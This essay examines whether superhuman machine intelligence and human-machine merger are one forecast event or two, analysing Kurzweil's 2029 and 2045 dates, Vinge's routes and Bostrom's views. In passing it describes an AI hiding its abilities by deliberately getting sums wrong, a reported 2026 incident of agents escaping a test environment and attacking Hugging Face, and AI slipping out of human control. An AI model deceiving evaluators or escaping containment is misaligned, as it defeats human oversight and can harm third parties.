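# Superhuman machine intelligence and the merging of humans with machines: one forecast event or two?

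## What the two forecasts are about

Futurists forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence and that people will join their minds to machines. Both forecasts often go by the name "the singularity", and writers disagree about whether they describe one event or two.

Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, opens his 2017 essay *The Merge* by saying that people in Silicon Valley like to discuss the year in which humans and machines will merge "or, if not, what year humans will get surpassed" by AI or by a genetically enhanced species. This wording presents the two forecasts as alternatives. He later predicts that superhuman AI and brain-machine interfaces will both arrive, so the alternatives he has in mind are outcomes for humans, who may either find a way to merge or fade out as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts the two forecasts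 in sequence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with machines reaching human level by 2029 and merger following by 2045.

### Machines that match people and machines that surpass them

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a human can. Superhuman machine intelligence, also called superintelligence, is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

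Good argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition do it better than any human engineer. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, but Kurzweil's epigraph ends just before it.) Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

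The argument needs less than the definition supplies. A machine that beat every human at designing AI, and was mediocre at poetry and law, could still start the loop. What the argument does need is that each gain in ability helps enough with the next one. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews an equation for the growth of knowledge that makes this condition precise:

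X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its rate of growth, g a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg takes this as a sign that some change of regime would come first, since hardly anyone believes in literally infinite progress. If φ is less than 1, X still grows, but by a shrinking percentage each year. For Good's machines, a φ below 1 would mean steady improvement and no explosion, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong unless there is reason to think φ is at least 1.

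Machines could also surpass people without an intelligence explosion. In another model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts very low, grows linearly as a + bt, and eventually passes the human level. This would probably surprise people, because they notice differences in ability near their own level far more readily than differences well below it.

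That simple model holds human intelligence constant, whereas to forecast merger is to forecast that human intelligence will change. Kurzweil agrees that biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, but he expects people to gain a machine part that at least doubles in power each year.

Opinions differ on how far apart the two machine thresholds are. Vinge thought that once anyone had built a machine equal to a human, more intelligent ones would follow shortly. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), leaves almost no gap between the two. His criterion for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which a program must converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He argues that by the time a program could pass, it would far exceed the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this, for example by getting some sums wrong, to avoid being recognized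 as a machine.

### Three grades of integration

Integration is any lasting coupling of a human mind with machines. It comes in three grades, which differ in where the machine sits.

At the lowest grade of merging, the machine stays outside the body and the person relies on it. Vinge's 1993 example was a person with a doctorate at a good computer workstation, a team he thought could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test then in existence. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching greater-than-human intelligence by improving humans with computers, rather than by building separate machines as AI research does. Altman's examples are more everyday and include the phone, the social media feed and the search engine.

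A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Vinge wrote that a direct link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who can otherwise communicate only by picking items from menus. He added that the link might not need very exact placement, because the brain can learn to use it. He thought a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new pathway to the brain seemed even harder to him.

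The most extreme form of merging is whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. No human brain has been emulated, but suppose that technicians scan one woman's brain in enough detail to reproduce how all its parts interact, then run the emulation. If it works, the computer is running something with her memories and habits of thought, and the technicians can start a second copy. AI can also be copied, and Sandberg singles out this property as one that would make extremely rapid economic growth likely.

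Forecasters who put a date on "merger" usually mean a very powerful brain-computer interface. Kurzweil equates the merging of human thought and digital technology with brain-computer interfaces, and expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex (the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought) to computers in the cloud. The machine part of a person's mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he gave something close to a criterion for merger: the non-biological portion of human intelligence "will predominate". A stroke patient who spells out words through an implant has a brain-computer interface but does not meet this criterion, because she still does all of her own thinking. Merger in this strong sense begins when machine processes do much of a person's thinking as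 part of her own mind.

Altman uses the word "merge" more loosely. He writes that a merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain, or that people could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Alex Hudson, responding to the essay on his blog in December 2017, objected that using a technology, or deferring to it, is not a sign of merging. He can measure a gap more accurately with a laser than with a tape, but the laser is still just a tool. If using tools counted as merging, crows would have begun to merge too. This seems right as a point about forecasting, because if the lowest grade of integration is enough, the merger happened long ago and nobody needs to predict it. Altman's claim is easier to defend if the phone marks the start of a process and the forecast is about how far that process will go.

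### How one word came to name both

The word "singularity" originally referred to neither forecast. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge, who did the most to link the word to intelligence, noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhumanity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, including AI and intimate links between people and computers. His definition leaves open who or what becomes superhumanly intelligent, so the word has covered both forecasts since then.

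Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the merging of humans with machines. In 2005 he described it as "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". In 2024 he wrote of people expanding their minds by merging with AI, and added, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He also expects superhuman machines, but as a step toward that event.

Writers then tried to clarify the vocabulary. Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, among them accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon past which prediction fails. He complained that writers conflate things that probably, but not necessarily, happen in parallel. His list has no separate entry for merger. It places Kurzweil under accelerating change, and the closest entry to merger is a "phase transition" in which posthuman or artificial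 intelligences succeed humanity, which again puts both forecasts under one heading. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, found that the careful accounts share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, whether the superintelligence is artificial or posthuman. The essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* has a separate part for each kind of superintelligence. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2013), reviewing that collection in *Review by Marcin Miłkowski*, still found that the concept could mean either an explosion of superhuman AI or the transformation of people into "posthuman cyborgs".

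The ambiguity causes practical problems when a forecast has a date, as in the headline "singularity by 2045". In PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, the singularity is the merging of human consciousness with AI. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". If by 2045 machines outdo people at everything and have escaped their control, but nobody has a computer connected to their neocortex, the BBC forecast has come true and the PC Gamer one has failed. If instead millions of people think with the help of machines that they control, the reverse is true. In either case, we can't judge whether the forecaster was right until he says which event he meant.

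Claims about the present show the same confusion. In July 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an industry analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. Jackson's criteria concern the independence of machines, so they can't be used to judge whether humans have merged with them. Yet the same article first describes Kurzweil's singularity as humans and computers merging around 2045, and later as a break in which machine intelligence overtakes humanity.

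Choosing a sense is necessary but may not be enough. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructed how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 and found that the date rests largely on the amount of computing power he expects the world to produce by then. The group says it is unclear why any particular event should happen at that level of production. A forecast of merger that others could check would have to specify how many people must have merged and how much of their thinking the machines must do.

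### What "distinct" could mean

Asking whether the two events are distinct runs together three questions, about definition, time and cause.

The definitions allow either event to happen without the other. Superhuman machine intelligence could clearly happen without a merger if the machines stayed in data centers and people's brains stayed as they are. A merger could happen without superhuman machine intelligence if a person and a fairly modest computer together outthought everyone else, while the computer alone would not. Emulation is harder to classify. An emulated mind that ran a million times faster than a brain would be a product of integration and also software that outpaced every living human, so it could fit both descriptions.

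The question of time is whether the two events happen at different dates. The lag is the time from the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence to the arrival of merger, and it is negative if merger comes first. Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart, but that gap is not quite the lag, because his 2029 date is for human-level AI rather than superhuman AI. If merging is a slow process with no agreed threshold, the lag has no definite value.

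The question of cause is whether one event would bring about or prevent the other. Superhuman machines might design the interfaces that people cannot, or they might leave people with no chance or no reason to merge. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. Kurzweil, for example, believes that the events are different and years apart, but that advances in AI help bring about the merger.

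There are four main positions on these questions. Kurzweil treats human-level AI and merger as stages with separate dates, the earlier one preparing for the later. Vinge sees a single threshold, greater-than-human intelligence, which both AI research and the amplification of human minds approach. Others expect people to think in close cooperation with computers for some time before any machine surpasses them. Altman regards merging as a gradual process that has already begun, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask what year it will happen.

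## Human-level AI in 2029, merger by 2045: Kurzweil's two dates

Of the four positions, Kurzweil's separates the two events most clearly. He expects human-level AI first because computers can copy what they have learned and brains can't. Kurzweil recalls that one of his companies spent years teaching a research computer to recognize continuous speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Any other computer could then download the result in seconds, whereas a person learning French has to start from the beginning. He therefore expects a machine that reaches human level to "soar past it". Because the capacity of their brains is fixed, people can't keep up by studying harder and will have to add machine capacity to their minds. That requires a connection to the brain, which human-level AI does not need.

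This argument supports an order of events but no particular dates. Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for two decades but has changed much of what he predicts for them.

### The dates from 1999 to 2026

The 2029 date goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which Kurzweil wrote separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, although people would still argue over how machine and human intelligence compared. Computers would also communicate through direct neural pathways. Humans and computers had merged only in his predictions for 2099. That chapter seems to describe a completed merger rather than the first cases, because he expected some people to merge much sooner. According to a 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, *'Human' machines*, he predicted that people would be able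 to copy their brains into a computer by the 2030s.

In 2005 Kurzweil kept 2029 and introduced 2045, but he was inconsistent about whether the merger comes before 2045. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), a Q&A about his book, he describes machines that match human intelligence within a quarter century, nanorobots in people's bodies and brains, and "an intimate merger" between the human species and its technology. Asked whether that is the singularity, he answers, "No, that's just the precursor." He says the singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. The book's jacket, however, calls the merging "the essence of the Singularity".

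*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. According to its jacket, AI will vastly outstrip people during the 2030s, and people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045, but in the text Kurzweil puts that connection in the 2030s. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a Science Friday interview from that June, he said that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change the prediction and was sticking with 2045. He repeated 2045 in an October 2025 lecture at MIT, which the university's school of humanities covered in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

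Both years also appear in an unsigned summary of a podcast from January 2026, Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*. According to the summary, Kurzweil now thinks the Turing test is too easy, since a machine could pass it by matching an ordinary person, and he defines human-level AI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. If the summary is right, he no longer believes a program that could pass the test would already exceed the best humans, but he has kept the 2029 date.

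### What he expects in the 2030s

In 2005 Kurzweil described robots the size of blood cells, billions of which would travel through the brain's capillaries. They would first scan the brain from the inside, at a resolution no outside scanner could reach. Later they would produce virtual reality from within the nervous system and let people communicate from brain to brain over the internet. By the time of the MIT lecture he was predicting far smaller robots, "the size of molecules", that would enter the brain "noninvasively, through the capillaries" in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. The neuroscientist David Linden doubts that nanorobots could do this, because he thinks the spaces in the brain are too small for them to move through. Kurzweil, who advises the brain-interface company Subsense, has not given up the idea.

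Kurzweil expects the connection to add layers to the neocortex, with "virtual neurons in the cloud" working alongside the biological ones. He thinks the added layers will allow more abstract thought. They would also be much faster, since neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. He told Science Friday that the experience would feel much like thinking does now. People already look things up on their phones, he said, but phones are slow, and it would be better if the thoughts appeared without typing.

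By Kurzweil's own criterion, merger takes place in the 2030s. The criterion was that the machine part of human intelligence would predominate, and in 2005 he expected that to happen "as we get to the 2030s". His 2024 forecast for the capacity of the machine part fits the same decade. The merged minds would then become enormously larger in 2045. This shortens the gap between human-level AI and merger from sixteen years to between one and ten. If superhuman machines also arrive in the 2030s, as forecast on the jacket of the 2024 book, the gap between their arrival and merger could be close to zero.

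Kurzweil does not present his forecast this way. At MIT he spoke of 2045 as the time "once we have fully merged with AI", so he may think of merging as a process that begins with the first links and ends that year. But that leaves open how people in 2045 would have to differ from people in 2039, apart from having more computing power.

### A billionfold, a millionfold, a thousandfold

Sources also differ on how large the increase in intelligence will be and what it applies to. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing, while the book's jacket had "trillions of times more powerful". IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) applies the billionfold increase to "our human machine civilization". Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* applies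 it to people, who multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created".

Later statements give smaller numbers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, the gain by 2045 is "many millions fold", and Kurzweil uses nearly the same words in his 2024 book. At MIT the figure was a millionfold. The Lifeboat Foundation summary gives a thousandfold for both 2035 and 2045, so it may mistakenly combine two stages.

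The drop can't be explained by the fact that the billion describes civilization and the million describes one person alone. If the world's computers have a billion times the capacity of the world's brains, and everyone gets an equal share, each person also gains a billionfold. The gain per person would be a millionfold if only a thousandth of the computing went into extending human minds, but Kurzweil proposes no such division. The distinction does show that the original number counts every computer in the world, whether or not it has any connection to a brain.

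### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all these numbers on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main evidence is a chart of how many computations per second a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, from 1939 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale the points fall roughly on a straight line, even though the machines changed from relays to transistors to integrated circuits.

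He also says, in Edge's *The Singularity*, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. The arithmetic is about right, since doubling today's rate every ten years gives roughly 15,000 years of progress over a century. But there is no agreed unit for measuring progress, so this claim is much harder to check than the one about computing.

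Critics mostly object that exponential growth ends. The physicist Paul Davies wrote that it "never lasts", and Theodore Modis argued that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but says that when one kind of hardware reaches the flat part of its curve, the pressure to find a successor increases. He estimates that a kilogram of well-organized matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second without producing much heat, while his forecast for 2045 needs only 10^26 for a thousand dollars. So the growth could continue for long enough, though it might not be fast enough to meet the date.

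### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The derivation takes up less than a page of the 2005 book. Here cps stands for calculations per second.

1. One human brain performs about 10^16 cps. Ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, therefore perform about 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10^17 cps.
3. The world will spend about a trillion dollars (10^12) a year on computing by then. That is a billion purchases of a thousand dollars each, and 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26. Each year's new computers will thus roughly equal all living human brains.
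4. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 cps. At the same level of spending, each year's new computers will provide 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35 cps, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil says the singularity will not come in the early 2030s, because the amount of computing available then "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He considers a billionfold expansion profound, so he sets the date at 2045.

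None of these steps concerns brain interfaces. They include no trend in how many neurons a device can record, how fast it can transmit, or how many people have one. The total of 10^35 would be the same if every computer stood in a data center and nobody had an electrode in their head. The result reads as a forecast of merger only because of the word "our" in Kurzweil's description of the machines as "this nonbiological portion of our intelligence". He has dated the merger if the machines are ours in the sense that a person's neocortex is hers. If "our" means only that people built them, the date is for a very large stock of computers, and the calculation would suit a forecast of superhuman machine intelligence at least as well.

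He still relies on the same kind of evidence. In *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I*, a 2024 interview, he holds up a sheet of paper with the line for computing power per dollar and says it shows why the singularity is just twenty years away.

### How fast computing would have to improve

Going from 10^17 to 10^26 cps for a thousand dollars is a billionfold improvement, or about thirty doublings. Kurzweil allows some thirteen years for it, so price-performance would have to double about every five months, much faster than any rate he reports. In 2005 he wrote that information technologies double in power about every year, which he said multiplies their power by "a billion in thirty years". At that rate, an improvement starting in the early 2030s would take until the early 2060s.

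By 2024 the measured rate was slower still. Kurzweil wrote that year that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months and, consistent with that rate, that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005. Yearly doubling would have produced an improvement of about 260,000 times over the same eighteen years. Kurzweil uses the best machine available in each period, so an unfavorable choice of machines does not explain the shortfall.

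The table shows when the world's yearly output of computing would exceed all human brains by various factors, if the two are equal in 2032 and spending stays at a trillion dollars a year.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (needed for 2045) | 2036 | 2041 | 2045 |
| 12 months (Kurzweil in 2005) | 2042 | 2052 | 2062 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil in 2024) | 2045 | 2059 | 2072 |

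In the bottom row, 2045 is the year of a thousandfold gain, the same number as in the podcast summary. This is probably a coincidence, because there is no sign that Kurzweil redid the calculation.

To defend a faster rate, Kurzweil could argue, as he does in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, that exponential growth is itself accelerating, so that a billionfold increase takes 25 years rather than 30. That would mean doubling every ten months, but between 2005 and 2023 the rate was slower than yearly doubling. He could also appeal to software. In a talk on the page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he points out that the real gain in computation is the hardware gain multiplied by the software gain. With hardware doubling every sixteen months, programs would have to double in efficiency about every eight months until 2045 to make up the difference. This may be possible, but the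 2005 calculation counts only hardware. Spending ten times as much money would bring the billionfold increase forward by only four or five years at the sixteen-month rate.

Part of the trouble may be that the book's starting figure is too low. In the 2005 questions and answers, a thousand dollars buys 10^19 cps by 2030, which equals a thousand human brains and is a hundred times the book's figure for the early 2030s. From that starting point, the doubling time needed for 2045 is a little under eight months. The book's estimate for 2080 (10^42 cps for a thousand dollars) also implies a doubling time of about eight months after 2045. Eight months is therefore perhaps a fairer reading of what Kurzweil had in mind, though it is still twice as fast as the rate he now reports.

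### A trillion calculations per second

The 2029 date also has a hardware condition, but Kurzweil's statement of it is unclear. He told Science Friday that he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to match human beings, and that this would happen in 2029. He did not say whether he meant a trillion in total or a trillion per dollar. A total of a trillion would be one ten-thousandth of his 2005 estimate for a single brain, and ordinary computers would have passed it long ago.

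A trillion per dollar makes much better sense. Just before, he had been describing his chart, which is in calculations per second per constant dollar and whose latest value he gave as 135 billion. At sixteen months per doubling, that value reaches a trillion in about 2027, in good time for 2029. (He also said that the improvement since 1939 was 75 quadrillionfold. The start and end values he quoted give about 19 quadrillion, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.)

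On this reading, a brain's worth of computing costs ten thousand dollars in 2029. In 2005 Kurzweil expected it to cost one thousand dollars by 2020. His hardware forecast is now ten times higher in price and nine years later, but his date for human-level AI has not moved. The slip weakens that date less than it might seem to, because a company that wants to build human-level AI can spend far more than a thousand dollars on computers. But it suggests that the date never depended on the price of a brain's worth of computing.

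### Why a billionfold?

AI Impacts sees nothing special about the billionfold figure, though it allows that this might be an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. But it sees no reason why the early 2030s, when the computers produced in a single year match all the brains on Earth combined, would not be disruptive enough.

Kurzweil's own remarks strengthen this objection. He argues that machines merely equal to people in capacity would be more powerful than people, because they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory and the ability to share skills, and would always run at full capacity, unlike human brains. If so, parity is already a large expansion. The threshold also depends on how much computing a brain does. Kurzweil uses 10^16 calculations per second for a system that reproduces what the brain accomplishes, and 10^19 for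 one that reproduces every neuron in all its complexity. With the second estimate, the computers of 2045 would surpass human brains by a factor of a million instead of a billion.

The choice of threshold matters more when growth is slower. If computing improved as quickly as the 2045 date requires, thresholds of a thousandfold and a billionfold would be only nine years apart, and Kurzweil could fairly say that the exact number was unimportant. At sixteen months per doubling, they are 27 years apart.

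AI Impacts also notes that the calculation compares the computers produced in one year with all living brains, when it should use all the computers in existence. The difference is small, because with a doubling time of five months, the total stock would be only about a quarter larger than the latest year's output.

### Software and the complexity brake

Kurzweil calls computing hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and expects the software to come from studying the brain. He says that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of brain research grow at a similar pace, and that working models follow soon after the data. In 2005 he thought it conservative to predict effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

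AI Impacts regards this as the main disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, and names Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen as one who disputes it. In 2011 Allen argued that brain research would run into a "complexity brake". In his view, scientists need ever more specialized knowledge and complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system, so their understanding does not accelerate along with their computers. Linden similarly accuses Kurzweil of confusing the collection of biological data, which may well grow exponentially, with insight, which does not.

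Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it contains relatively little information. He had given the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, as an example in 2005. It contains more than half of the brain's neurons but only a few types of cell, and the genome describes one basic wiring pattern that development repeats billions of times. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated the cerebellum with more than ten thousand neurons and 300,000 synapses. They tested the simulation on a standard learning task, in which a person hears a tone together with a puff of air to the eye and, after one or two hundred trials, blinks at the tone alone. After they tuned the simulation, it matched the results from people and animals reasonably well. When they deleted parts of the network, it failed in the same way as rabbits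 with a damaged cerebellum.

This is fairly good evidence that scientists can understand a brain region without tracing every connection. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, since Kurzweil says the cerebellum is better understood than other regions because it is so uniform.

The argument from the genome also supports Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI much more than his 2045 date for merger. The genome's compact design may be enough to build a mind in general, but extending a particular woman's mind requires knowing how forty years of experience have shaped her neocortex, and that information is not in her genome. Kurzweil makes the same point when he explains that he can't download another person's French because the knowledge lies in a vast pattern of connections and chemical concentrations in that person's brain.

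AI has advanced enormously since 2011, even though there was still no working model of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In 2024 Kurzweil attributed the advances to new algorithms, very large amounts of data and cheaper computing. So Allen may have been right that neuroscience would be slow but wrong that AI would have to wait for it. In that case, the complexity brake would do little to delay human-level AI, but it could delay a thought-carrying link to the neocortex by decades. Human-level AI would still come before the merger, as Kurzweil predicts, but the gap between them would be longer than he expects.

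### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil often supports his dates by pointing to his earlier predictions. According to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, an article on his press page, he claims by his own grading to have been right on 86 percent of 147 predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book into separate statements and had volunteers grade each one from true to false. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were about evenly split, but they judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be false.

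Kurzweil's best prediction may turn out to be that AI will reach human level in 2029. He told Science Friday that when he first made it, specialists at a Stanford conference agreed that machines would get there but thought it would take a hundred years on average, and none expected it within thirty. This is his own account of the meeting, but few people would now call 2029 absurd.

His predictions about the human body have been much less accurate. In 1999 he expected life expectancy to exceed one hundred by 2019, and no country came close. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging during the 2010s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that in 2009 Kurzweil claimed technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not seem to have happened. He also predicts a "longevity escape velocity", the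 point at which medicine adds a year to a person's life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2024 he said at the South by Southwest festival that diligent people would reach it by 2029. A few months later he gave Science Friday a range from 2029 to 2035, and at MIT in 2025 he said roughly 2032.

Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) criticizes Kurzweil for treating technological progress as a straight line and ignoring its detours and dead ends. The criticism fits medicine and nanotechnology better than computing, where progress has followed his line fairly well, though more slowly than he predicted. Computers improve through design and manufacturing, whereas treatments for aging and robots in the brain's capillaries have to work in living people. His forecast of merger therefore depends on the kind of prediction he has most often got wrong.

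In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, which is supposed to connect brains to computers, to mature in the 2020s. That left two decades between the first nanorobots and the singularity. In 2024 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s, about ten years later than in his earlier forecast, but he still dated the merger to 2045.

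## One threshold with several routes

Kurzweil gives merger its own date because he expects it to follow human-level AI. Vinge gave one range of years for a single event, the first appearance of greater-than-human intelligence, and treated machines and merger as competing routes to it. Vinge's main critics accept that there are several routes but deny that they would reach that point at about the same time. If machines get there decades earlier, merger is a separate, later event.

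### Four routes and one window

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways science might produce superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users could reasonably count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the natural human intellect.

These routes don't match the two forecasts neatly. A computer that became superhumanly intelligent would fulfill the forecast of superhuman machines, and a person made superhuman by a computer interface would probably fulfill the forecast of merging. A network that became superhumanly intelligent together with its users would partly fulfill both. But a genius produced by genetic engineering would fulfill neither, so Vinge's singularity could happen without either forecast coming true.

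Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The window covers all four routes, and he did not date them separately. He kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk in July 2010. He wrote there that people might fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans intellectually.

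The case for counting these routes as one event is that the consequences depend on how intelligent the new beings are, whatever they are made of. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would apply to any of them, so whichever route succeeded first could soon open the others, unless the first superhuman beings had no wish to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the third chapter, he thinks different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks but could all ultimately lead to one another.

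The time between the two events would depend on the speed of the transition. Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, with a hard takeoff, which might last less than a hundred hours. In a soft takeoff, people with good interfaces might keep pace with the machines, and it could be hard to tell whether people or machines had crossed the threshold first. A hard takeoff in AI would be over before anyone could have a new interface implanted.

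Vinge also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that the event would happen, as Bostrom later did. This argument is strongest if the routes are independent. Suppose each of four routes has a 40 percent chance of success by some year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent if they are independent, but only 40 percent if they all succeed or all fail together. Vinge noted that three of his four routes depend on better computer hardware. One member of the group reading Bostrom's book objected, in the comments on *SRG 4*, that there "aren't really many paths, and they are not independent".

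Inadequate hardware could have blocked all three routes at once. Vinge considered whether single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have put the computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. In that case, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work. The price-performance of computers kept improving, so this danger seems to have passed, although that doesn't show that neurons are simple.

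### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. In humans, he wrote, "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Someone trying to improve a person starts with a working mind, so they don't have to work out what people really are and then build all of it into a machine.

Most of the projects he proposed did not require brain implants. One was software for hill climbing, a method of solving a problem by making repeated small improvements, with displays that would let a person's intuition guide the search. He wanted decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving them information. He also suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments and treating an office team and its network as a "combination organism". He thought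 the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list.

Vinge was less optimistic about direct links to the brain. A slow link for stroke patients, at 100 bits per second, seemed feasible to him. A faster one through the optic nerve, at about a million bits per second, would require researchers to know the fine-scale architecture of vision. He thought the problem became "vastly more intractable" if the link was to add to the brain's existing pathways. Simply putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain would certainly not work, in his view. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, in which the grid would be present while the brain was forming. The idea seems to be that a developing brain could organize itself around the new input in a way that an adult brain could not.

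This counts against the idea that merger is the easy route. If a fast new pathway has to be in place before birth, adults can't acquire one, and the first people to have one would still need to grow up. Vinge's argument that humans have a head start applies much better to people working with computers through screens and networks than to an implant that carries thoughts.

The argument also assumes that the builders of an AI would need to understand what they were building, which was a reasonable premise in 1993. But in 2014 Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that massive amounts of hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight. He thought this path undesirable because it could succeed without people fully understanding the result. AI has since advanced in roughly this way. Humans do embody solutions to very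 hard problems, but AI developers did not need to understand those solutions before they could make progress.

Vinge himself became more guarded about the human part. In 2010 he wrote that, in this context, biological life "doesn't have legs", because even very good networks could connect only a few billion people, while the machine side had much more room to grow. He also paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin's picture of humans closely coupled with computers, in which the computers act as a "neo-neocortex" and the organic part supplies desires and goals. Such a person would certainly have merged with machines, but most of the growth in her intelligence would come from the same hardware and software that AI uses. A forecast date for human amplification would then be hard to separate from one for machine intelligence.

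Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he could not convince himself that it would. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have evolved a readiness to fight that a newly designed mind might lack.

### Bostrom's case against interfaces

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers any sufficiently capable intellect, whatever its origin. In his second chapter, he compares five routes to it: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations.

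According to *SRG 4*, he thinks emulation and biological enhancement are both likely to succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technology, whereas the path to AI is harder to predict and may involve sudden jumps. Genetic methods such as iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single generation, might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Networks and organizations are already improving slowly. He thinks interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence.

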